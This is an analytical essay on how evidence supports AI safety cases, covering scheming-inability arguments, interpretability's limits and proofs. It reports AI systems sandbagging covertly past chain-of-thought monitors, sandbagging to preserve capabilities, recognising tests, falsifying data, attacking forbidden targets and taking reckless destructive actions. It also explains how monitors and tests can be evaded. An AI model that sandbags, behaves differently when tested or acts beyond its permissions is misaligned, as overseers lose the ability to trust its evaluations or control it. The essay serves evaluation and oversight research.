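| The gap between precursor and danger is large enough | Past gaps offer a guide, but the next may differ | Not robustly |
| The testers track everything that raises capability | Honest company records can largely check it | May be feasible |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | A track record can check it | No track record existed in 2024 |

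Whether the fifth assumption holds depends on how often the company tests. Suppose it tests each time the computing power used for training grows fourfold, and the dangerous ability needs three times as much computing power as the precursor. If the precursor appears just after one test, the dangerous ability will appear before the next. A better training method could narrow the gap between the two abilities or produce both at once.

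A forecast of what a future system can do is harder to defend than a test of an existing one, because the company can't examine the future system yet. If the forecast misses a capability that people could misuse, the company could still catch it by testing the new system before release. But that test may come too late to prevent harm by the system itself, which could happen before release.

### Arguments that a system is unable to scheme

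Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show where such assumptions enter a full argument. By scheming they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They divide the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes the harm, if it schemes).

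An inability argument uses capability evaluations to show that the first or the third factor is small. It has four steps:

1. Map the abilities that could lead to harm and how they depend on one another. The argument assumes that the map leaves out nothing relevant.
2. Write tasks that measure those abilities. Either every ability must have a task, or failure on the existing tasks must predict failure on the missing ones. The tasks must also be realistic enough to predict what the system could do in use.
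3. Run the tasks and estimate the chance that the system can do each one. This is where the argument assumes adequate elicitation, including that the system isn't sandbagging.
4. Combine the estimates into a probability that the system has the dangerous ability.

The fourth step usually needs an assumption too, because multiplying the separate estimates is right only if successes on the different tasks are independent.

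An argument based on the first factor also assumes that a system unable to scheme can't cause the harm in question. But a malicious person could train a fairly simple system to insert security holes when it receives a signal, and the system wouldn't have to plan anything. To rule this out, a company needs other evidence, such as strict security around its training data.

Balesni and colleagues say a company can argue that a system isn't sandbagging because it is unable to, because monitors would notice, or because training has prevented it. The first argument can be circular. Sandbagging takes much the same reasoning as scheming, so a company can't use a system's low score on tests of that reasoning to show that the score was honest. Balesni and colleagues therefore rule out this argument for tests of the abilities that sandbagging requires.

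To prevent sandbagging, a tester can train the system further on excellent answers to tasks like those in the test. If it learns to do well on these, failing convincingly on new tasks from the same source should be hard. This assumes that the system can't resist the training and that the example answers are at least as good as its own best work. The examples also have to suit its strengths. If they solve physics problems with algebra, but the system is much better at using simulation, the training may hide its real ability. In tasks with many steps, the system's earlier actions can also lead to situations unlike the examples. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that there are no examples to train on for attacks that nobody has discovered.

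Testers can also evaluate a series of increasingly capable systems and investigate any unexpected drop or plateau in a dangerous ability. This method assumes that the ability grows predictably and that the systems differ only in size and computing power. A system that underperformed just enough to stay on the trend would not be detected.

### Measurements of sandbagging

The monitoring argument has become harder to make since 2024. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and another AI system can read this "chain of thought" for signs of sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues thought that monitoring outputs could work as long as a system couldn't scheme in disguised language or without writing its reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute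 (UK AISI) estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve 30.9-minute mathematics problems half the time, while Sol could do the same for 3.6-minute problems.

OpenAI measured how well its monitors detect sandbagging by telling Astra to sandbag. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the instruction lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The monitor then reviewed the questions that the system had answered correctly without the instruction and wrongly with it. When OpenAI also told Astra and Sol to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's cases but nearly all of Sol's. On a set of 50 software tasks, it caught none of Astra's cases.

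The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also covers the system's actions, did little better. It caught almost none of the sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions and 2.1% on the software tasks when Astra was trying to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

These results show that Astra can sandbag covertly when told to, but not that it does so by choice. OpenAI also found that when it asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while writing software, a monitor that saw everything always detected it. This limit may not prevent sandbagging, though, because picking a wrong answer doesn't take much reasoning.

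There is some evidence that models sandbag without a direct instruction. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5, a widely used system, sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals the testers gave it strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. These results don't show how often GPT-5 sandbags in ordinary capability tests.

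Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging". This is also a claim of absence, and its strength as evidence about the system depends on the share of sandbagging that Anthropic's monitors would catch. OpenAI's figures for Astra don't measure that share, because they come from a different system and different monitors.

*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to identify because it means performing below one's ability, which may be unknown. OpenAI could identify Astra's sandbagged answers only because it also had honest ones. The paper tests whether a system is inclined to sandbag by giving it data-analysis questions under two conditions. In one, a note says that the questions belong to a dangerous-capability evaluation and that high scorers will undergo a procedure that significantly reduces their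 capabilities. In the other, the system sees only the question.

A tester can measure the effect of such a note on the score by adding it to a random half of the questions, and the random assignment makes the comparison valid by design. A clear drop would show that the system can do better than it did with the note. But if the system sandbags both with and without the note, the scores will match.

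Another method comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On questions with four possible answers, someone who knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing. Guessing would produce a score of 30 or lower out of 200 only about once in 2,400 tests, so someone who scores 30 must have known many of the answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied the idea to small AI systems told to underperform. The systems favoured particular positions in the list, regardless of which answers were there, rather than avoiding the right answers.

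A score far below chance reveals hidden knowledge, but a score at or above chance doesn't rule it out. A test for below-chance scores would have missed Astra, which still got 68.9% right. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found a preference for certain answer positions by studying the pattern of answers. It notes that a more sophisticated system could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a system that lacks the knowledge.

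### Knowing that it is a test

A system can deliberately behave differently in tests only if it can recognise them. Srivastava's worst-case systems misbehave on inputs that are common in use and rare in testing. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell testing from use, would let a real system do something similar.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 AI systems could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each system several questions about where a transcript came from. They calculated how often the system gave a random evaluation transcript a higher "evaluation" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6,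 and newer systems did better than older ones from the same company.

A system could hide an ability from evaluators even if it recognized tests imperfectly. For example, if it spotted 80% of tests and mistook 20% of real conversations for tests, it could hide the ability in most tests and still use it in most real conversations.

The figures depend partly on how the researchers built the collection. Every system was more likely to judge transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be real, and authorship explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues correct for this. They measure only whether a system can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted.

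Evaluators study unprompted awareness by searching the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. In OpenAI's card for Astra, Apollo Research reports such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

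Counting a system's remarks about being tested can miss awareness that it doesn't express. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal states largely distinguished tests from real use, although Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on 54,218 coding tasks rebuilt from real internal use, and Astra had 53% fewer serious violations. When OpenAI dropped the tasks on which either system had mentioned being tested, Astra had about 57% fewer. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, but this check can't rule out unexpressed awareness.

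In 2025 Anthropic decided that one set of test results for Claude Haiku 4.5 was too unreliable to publish in full. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it said the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, which involved blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The test suite consisted of variations on these three, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so.

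METR (2026), an independent evaluator that examined GPT-5.6 Sol, warns that much better results from a future system could be a reason for more concern, because the system might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't determine whether it has without deep access to a company's internal systems.

Evaluation awareness also makes success in a test less conclusive when the question is how a system chooses to behave. Completing a hacking task shows that a system is able to hack, whatever it believed at the time, but a system that attacks a forbidden target may have done so because it recognised a simulation. UK AISI saw Astra attack out-of-bounds targets on a simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded the internet more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but UK AISI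 doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. The runs establish that Astra could carry out the attacks, but applying the rates to real networks requires assuming that Astra would behave the same way there.

### Positive controls

When red-teaming or any other elicitation method fails to find an ability, the result is hard to interpret unless the method has also been tried on a system known to have that ability. Scientists call this test a positive control. If the method misses the ability in the known system too, it is too weak, and its result on the new system is little evidence that the ability is absent.

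Suppose the method reveals the ability in all ten capable systems tested. The 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%, so it might still miss 26% of capable systems. If its success rate is at least 74% and it never reports an ability that isn't there, then not finding the ability in a new system lowers the odds that the system has it by a factor of at least 3.9. A starting probability of 50% would fall to about 21% or less.

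This calculation treats the ten systems as random draws from a population that includes the new one, so it still assumes that the new system would respond to the method as they did.

Li and colleagues provide a reason to doubt this. They found that questions chosen for revealing evaluation awareness well in one system could do little better than guessing in another. Using one fixed set for every system lowered the measured awareness by up to 0.08 on their scale. They solved the problem by choosing the questions separately for each system, using transcripts whose origin they knew. A tester looking for an unknown dangerous ability has no such known answers for a new system, because the system's maximum score is what the test is supposed to find out.

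OpenAI's sandbagging experiment was a positive control for its monitors, since the company knew the sandbagging was present. Because the detection rates were low, the absence of an alarm on a single task is weak evidence that the system did not sandbag on it. The absence of alarms over many tasks might be stronger evidence. If a monitor catches 2.1% of sandbagged tasks and its misses are independent, a system that sandbags on 50 tasks has a 65% chance of triggering at least one alarm. If the system uses the same method every time and the monitor misses it for the same reason, the chance could be close to 2.1%. A single alarm would also be hard to interpret if the monitor had a high rate of false alarms.

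Applying these rates to a system that sandbags for its own reasons requires assuming that it hides its abilities about as well as a system instructed to sandbag. It might hide them better or worse. Testers can vary the instructions and the systems, and drop any monitor that fails, but passing these tests wouldn't show that a monitor works against a kind of sandbagging that nobody has produced on purpose.

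One control a tester could use is to give the new system itself a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. If the system does the harmless task well but fails the dangerous one, the tester has reason to suspect sandbagging or refusal. If it fails both, the tools and prompts may be poor, or the system may have recognised the purpose of both tasks.

### A trial with 153 novices

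Even an accurate score on a capability test doesn't show how much an AI system would help a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues studied this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI systems as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for the experiments. The AI systems came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

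The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Interpreting this result doesn't require a theory of how people learn biology, because participants were assigned to groups at random. If AI access made no difference to whether anyone finished, the same nine people would have finished whichever group they were in, and chance alone would have put at least four of them in the AI group about 76% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that AI helped people finish.

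The trial also isn't strong evidence that AI didn't help. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

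Other results favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. But random assignment doesn't guarantee that the second comparison is valid, because people decided whether to keep coming, and AI access may have influenced who did.

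Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and take this to mean that a multiplier above 2.6 is unlikely. That limit is model-dependent because it assumes that effects on different tasks vary around a common value and that a "typical" task resembles these five.

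Random assignment also supports conclusions only about the people in the trial. They were volunteers from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, and were not a random sample of the world's novices. Extending the result to other novices is a fairly modest step, but extending it to experts is a much larger one, since experts are better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues suggest may reflect a lack of skill in using it.

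The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't require participants to combine the steps into a complete project, so real attempts could be harder than the trial. But a determined group with more time, specialised biology software or better scaffolding could find the work easier than the participants did. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

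Newer AI systems pose the same problem. On 322 virology troubleshooting questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, while 36 expert virologists averaged 22%. The trial is a reason not to treat such scores as a measure of practical help, since systems that did well on biology benchmarks made no clear difference to completion. But it can't show that the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work has stayed the same size. A company that cites the trial as evidence about a system released in late 2026 is assuming that it is no more helpful to novices than the systems of mid-2025. Another trial could test that assumption, although the systems might change again while it ran. During the eight weeks of this trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the AI group received both.

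## What interpretability findings establish

An AI system that hides an ability can produce the same test results as one that lacks it. To tell them apart, researchers may use mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network's activations produce its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that safety guarantees based on a partial understanding may fail unexpectedly.

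Suppose researchers switch off a group of neurons and an AI system stops lying in a test game. They could then make any of these claims:

- "Switching off these neurons stopped the lies on these 200 prompts."
- "These neurons are the mechanism behind the system's lies."
- "These neurons are inactive in ordinary use, so the system isn't deceiving its users."

Good records are enough to establish the first claim. The second could still be false, because the neurons might do something more general that lying in this game happens to require. The third claim depends on the second and also assumes that the system has no other way to deceive.

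### Four methods

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose a language model reads "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" and predicts "Anna". The researchers run it again with the names swapped, save the activation of one component, and paste it into the first run. The component's effect is

S = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)),

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, M is the component's activation on a prompt, and Y is how strongly the network prefers "Anna" to "Tom". Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that researchers can calculate this effect exactly for a given pair of prompts. Medical researchers can't do the same, because they never see one patient both with and without a drug.

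A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. Researchers usually choose it using scores like S, then check whether it still gives the full network's answers on its own.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Software then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A probe is simpler and reads only one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true.

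A fourth method, causal abstraction, starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. Researchers look for activations that correspond to the algorithm's variables, change both in the same way, and check whether the model's output still matches the algorithm's.

### What the methods assume

Researchers usually support their explanations with a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the network's answers. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that such a score is not enough for a causal claim. A good score means that the explanation fits the data, but another explanation might fit equally well. Choosing between them requires identification, which means that only one explanation is consistent with the data and stated assumptions. The last column of this table adapts Lin and Liu's list of assumptions.

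| Method | Observed fact | Usual inference | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Replacing these activations changed the output | This circuit produces the behaviour | The circuit includes every relevant pathway, and the patch doesn't activate one that is normally idle |
| Sparse autoencoder | Turning up this feature changed the output | The network computes with this concept | The features are the network's own basic units, each stands for one concept, and none are missing |
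| Causal abstraction | Matching changes gave matching outputs | The network runs this algorithm | The search found a real match and not an accident of the fitting |
| Probe with erasure | Erasing this information left the output unchanged | The network doesn't use the information | The erasure removed every copy of it |

An invented example shows how a patch can mislead. Suppose a number inside the network, *a*, is 1 when the answer is "Anna" and −1 when it is "Tom", and *a* determines the output. A second number, *b*, always has the same value as *a* but affects nothing later in the network. A third, *c*, would push the output toward "Anna" if it were 1, but it is always 0.

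Researchers who don't know this might patch along the diagonal between b and c, from an "Anna" prompt into a "Tom" prompt. The patch changes b from −1 to 0 and c from 0 to 1, and the output moves toward "Anna". The network normally uses neither number, but the result makes it look as if the researchers have found where it stores the answer. Lin and Liu cite Makelov and colleagues, who demonstrated this kind of illusion in 2024.

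Experiments have also cast doubt on the autoencoder assumptions. Lin and Liu describe work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one that used the same data. The larger dictionary may simply be more complete. If so, a safety case can't treat the absence of a "deception" feature from a dictionary as evidence that the AI system has no concept of deception.

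Rewording a sentence can also change which features are active. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. For an autoencoder on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, roughly 11 of the 20 stayed the same when one word was replaced with a synonym, and about five did when the whole sentence was rephrased. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, about 14 stayed the same after the full rephrasing. In one example, a synonym changed a request's main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor reading only the features would have let the request through. Some of this instability comes from the network itself, since GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed after 21% of the one-word substitutions.

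### A control with scrambled labels

The usual mistake with probes is to assume that the network uses any information a probe can read. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested this assumption by planting a known cause. Small language models read that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then answered multiple-choice questions. In three of them, this raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, most of the models almost never mentioned the expert.

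The systems might still have been using the expert's choice when they wrote their explanations. In one system, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted the choice with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Editing the activations along that direction affected the start of the explanation more than editing along a random one. Many researchers would accept this as evidence that the system used the choice.

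Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction the same way, but with scrambled labels for the expert's choice. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, although it contained no information about which option the expert had chosen. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not show that the system used this information. The system might still use it in a form that the edits missed.

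The scrambled-label control makes one assumption falsifiable. A fourth system passed the test on one measure, but the real and scrambled edits differed in size, which could explain the result.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers to see whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them partially, and none ran a test that could have falsified the causal claim. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and three did so in part. The other two were critiques of interpretability methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

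In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They again found no sections on identification assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which don't include sections of the main text, so finding none in 30 papers adds almost no evidence to the first audit's finding of none in ten. Agreement between the coders was also low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.26 on whether papers disclosed assumptions and 0.43 on whether they substituted validation for identification.

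The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They borrow the norm from economics, which expects researchers who claim that a policy had an effect to say what would make the claim wrong. Critics might reply that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need this formality, or that authors will paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu answer that authors can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims, and that reviewers should look for assumptions with real tests. Even an incomplete list is useful for a safety case, because each listed assumption can then have its own label.

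### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether interpretability's own criteria single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

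Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates, which gives about 45,500 explanations. The reverse approach started with two candidate algorithms and tested them against the network by causal abstraction. Both matched perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

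The totals count the same algorithm in different neurons as different explanations, though that difference may not matter for every purpose. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

The choice of explanation hardly matters to a user for "exclusive or", because there are only four possible inputs and every explanation gives the same answers for them. Tests of a language model cover a tiny share of its possible inputs, so two explanations could agree on every tested prompt and make opposite predictions about an untested one. Untested prompts are where an explanation would be most useful to a safety case.

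### Whether two auditors would agree

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same software on the same system would describe its logic in compatible ways. The study examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom.

Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, including how to search for a circuit, disable the rest of the network and score the result. Every option came from published software. One search method crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size-selection rule. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the computation was spread.

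Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers. The second most common (28%) attributed it to a few components, mostly in late layers. Even at the loosest tolerance considered, Mahale would accept a statement for filing only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agreed on it.

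Standardising how circuits were scored reduced disagreement more than standardising any other choice, but 59.4% of pairs still yielded different statements. Under the strictest controls, Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and reduced the statement to the dominant layers, and the disagreement rate was 27.1%. That average includes the largest circuits, which all yielded the same statement. Among circuits with only ten connections, about 45% of pairs differed on the fuller statement.

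The discovered circuits contain information. They differed on which layers were dominant 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for randomly chosen circuits of equal size. The overall comparison was misleading. It made the discovered circuits look less consistent than random ones because a large random circuit touches every component of the network and so always leads to the same statement.

Mahale tested whether the different circuits were interchangeable parts of one mechanism, which would make the disagreement less serious. The test compared which sentences each circuit completed correctly. After correcting for chance, the agreement was almost zero (0.015), so the circuits were generally not doing the same thing.

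These figures come from one small system and one task, and a planned repetition on a second system had not yet been run. The 73.2% also gives every combination equal weight. Real auditors might mostly use the same default settings and agree more often, although that agreement would come from the defaults and not from the AI system. Méloux and colleagues (2026) provide some broader evidence. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on up to three tasks, and found that circuits changed substantially when they resampled the prompts or altered the settings.

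### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation can also contribute to a guarantee that doesn't require anyone to trust the explanation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Each proof consists of a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

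Researchers use the explanation to decide which parts of the network they can simplify. The proof then assumes that everything left out takes the worst possible values. Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 5 points over its rivals. If researchers can prove from the weights that the rest of the network changes the lead by at most 2 points, the network's answer must be right. If the explanation is poor, the rest might be able to change the lead by 8 points, and the proof has to count the answer as wrong even if the network gets it right. A wrong explanation therefore lowers the proved accuracy, but the bound remains true.

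Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each network gave about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower one, then copied the number that received the most attention.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. Checking them all proves the exact accuracy without explaining how the model works, but it takes far more computation than the alternatives.

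| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's three pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of the remainder | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof shows that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences built from them. Proofs that take less computation do not need to check the whole first group, because they use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. For proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be higher for networks that matched this description more closely.

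These bounds are established outright for a fully specified network when every input is equally likely, except for details of computer arithmetic, which need separate treatment. They don't depend on the explanation being unique. Another explanation might give a better bound, and both bounds would be true.

Accuracy bounds offer a way to compare rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two research teams that studied networks trained on the same algebra task and proposed incompatible mechanisms. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converted those explanations and a new one into accuracy bounds. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, and according to the paper, the earlier ones did not fully explain the networks. Tighter bounds are evidence that an explanation captures more of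 what the network does, but they can't rule out a better explanation.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Even in one-layer networks, when Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, each approximation was close, but the proof had to allow for all the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy was trivial. They suspect that larger networks will often have leftover "noise" with no short explanation for why it doesn't build up.

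*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula that shows how quickly such limits can grow. If ε is the error limit after one layer, and the next layer can stretch a difference by a factor of at most K, then

new limit = K × ε + error added by the next layer.

If each layer can at most double the error it receives (K = 2) and adds up to 0.01 of its own, the upper bound on the error after 30 layers is more than 10 million. The actual errors might mostly cancel, but we can't assume this in the proof without showing why they would.

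A second obstacle was that someone had to write each proof by hand. The paper addresses this with a general recipe for building a proof from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features for many layers. On a story-writing language model with 33 million parameters, the recipe gave meaningful bounds within individual layers of one type but not for the whole network. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%.

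Ladner and Althoff try to prove that an autoencoder's output stays close to the activations it reconstructs, even when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. They built a region containing the altered activations, then used verification software to compute an upper bound on the gap anywhere in that region. For GPT-2, the gap was larger in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 across all the synonyms. The verifier can't yet track the changes through a whole language model, so they treat each layer separately.

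Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might replace the worst case with a typical case by assuming that unexplained errors are unrelated. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does something similar when it estimates rare failures from a network's structure. This approach makes larger networks more manageable but gives up the main advantage of a compact proof. If the errors are related, the estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a proved bound would only be loose.

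### Interpretability in system cards

Companies already use interpretability to assess how their AI systems behave. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the system sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

If an analysis like this relies on features or a probe, researchers have observed only that a pattern labelled as rule-breaking was active during the actions. Concluding that the system represented its own conduct as wrong assumes that the label is accurate, but the pattern might respond to any text about rules, including the instructions that the system was violating. Calling the system "aware" also suggests that the representation influenced its decision. Researchers could test this by editing the pattern and comparing the result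 with a scrambled-label control. The conclusion would then be partly checkable, but it would still depend on assumptions as well as observations.

According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview for unspoken awareness of being tested, then suppressed the relevant representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

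Suppressing a system's awareness of being tested would not by itself show whether that awareness affects its behaviour. If the system behaved the same after the edit, the awareness might not have mattered, or the edit might have left another copy of the information intact. If it behaved worse, it might have been behaving well only because it recognised the test, or the edit might have disrupted something unrelated. Edits of similar size in other directions would help to separate these explanations. If the system still recognised tests after the edit, that would show the suppression was incomplete.

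### Useful without being unique

Defenders of interpretability can reply that an explanation can be useful without being the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues (2025) discuss this view and cite the debate over patching illusions, in which defenders of one patching method answered that its explanations still let researchers predict and change a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly count success on new data and on practical tasks as reasons to prefer an explanation.

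Many uses of interpretability findings do not require an explanation of how the network works. Suppose a company edits one direction in an AI system's activations for a random half of 10,000 prompts, and harmful answers are much rarer in that half. The random assignment supports the conclusion that the edit reduced harmful answers on those prompts, whatever the direction represents. A company can also measure how many harmful conversations a probe catches in a labelled random sample without knowing why the probe works. Srivastava's sample-size theorem for white-box testers likewise depends on a probe's error rates, not on an explanation of the network.

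But the evidence is then behavioural and has the same limits as other behavioural evidence. The edit might fail on a new kind of prompt, and the probe might miss a kind of deception that wasn't in the sample. Companies hope interpretability will help with situations they can't test, such as a rare trigger or a system waiting for a real opportunity to cause harm. For those, they need a reason to think the same mechanism will operate, which again requires the assumptions about completeness and identification.

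Claims of absence are the hardest to support. To conclude from an AI system's internals that the system isn't deceptive, a company has to assume that its methods would recognise deception in any form the system might use. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that reading the code reveals nothing useful beyond what running it would. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble a network in this way, but the possibility of such scrambling rules out a method that works on every set of weights. ARC therefore wants to follow a network's structure as it forms during training.

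A finding can undermine a safety case under much weaker assumptions than it would need to support one. Suppose a company argues that its test results can be trusted because its AI system can't tell tests from real use. If a simple probe can distinguish the two using the system's activations, on new examples that don't differ in length, author or other obvious ways, then the activations contain information that separates them. The probe doesn't show that the system uses this information, but the company would still need a different reason for trusting the test results, even if nobody knows the full mechanism.

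## Mathematical proofs of safety and their premises

Suppose engineers want to prove that a hospital delivery robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The robot travels at up to 4 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and slows by 4 metres per second for each second of braking. At top speed it covers 0.4 metres while reacting and 4²/(2 × 4) = 2 metres while braking. If it brakes whenever an obstacle comes within 2.5 metres, it always stops at least 10 centimetres from the obstacle.

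On a wet floor, the brakes might work only half as well. The robot would then need 4.4 metres to stop, and would hit the obstacle at about 2.8 metres per second. The theorem would still be true, but it assumes a certain braking strength, so it would no longer apply to this robot on this floor.

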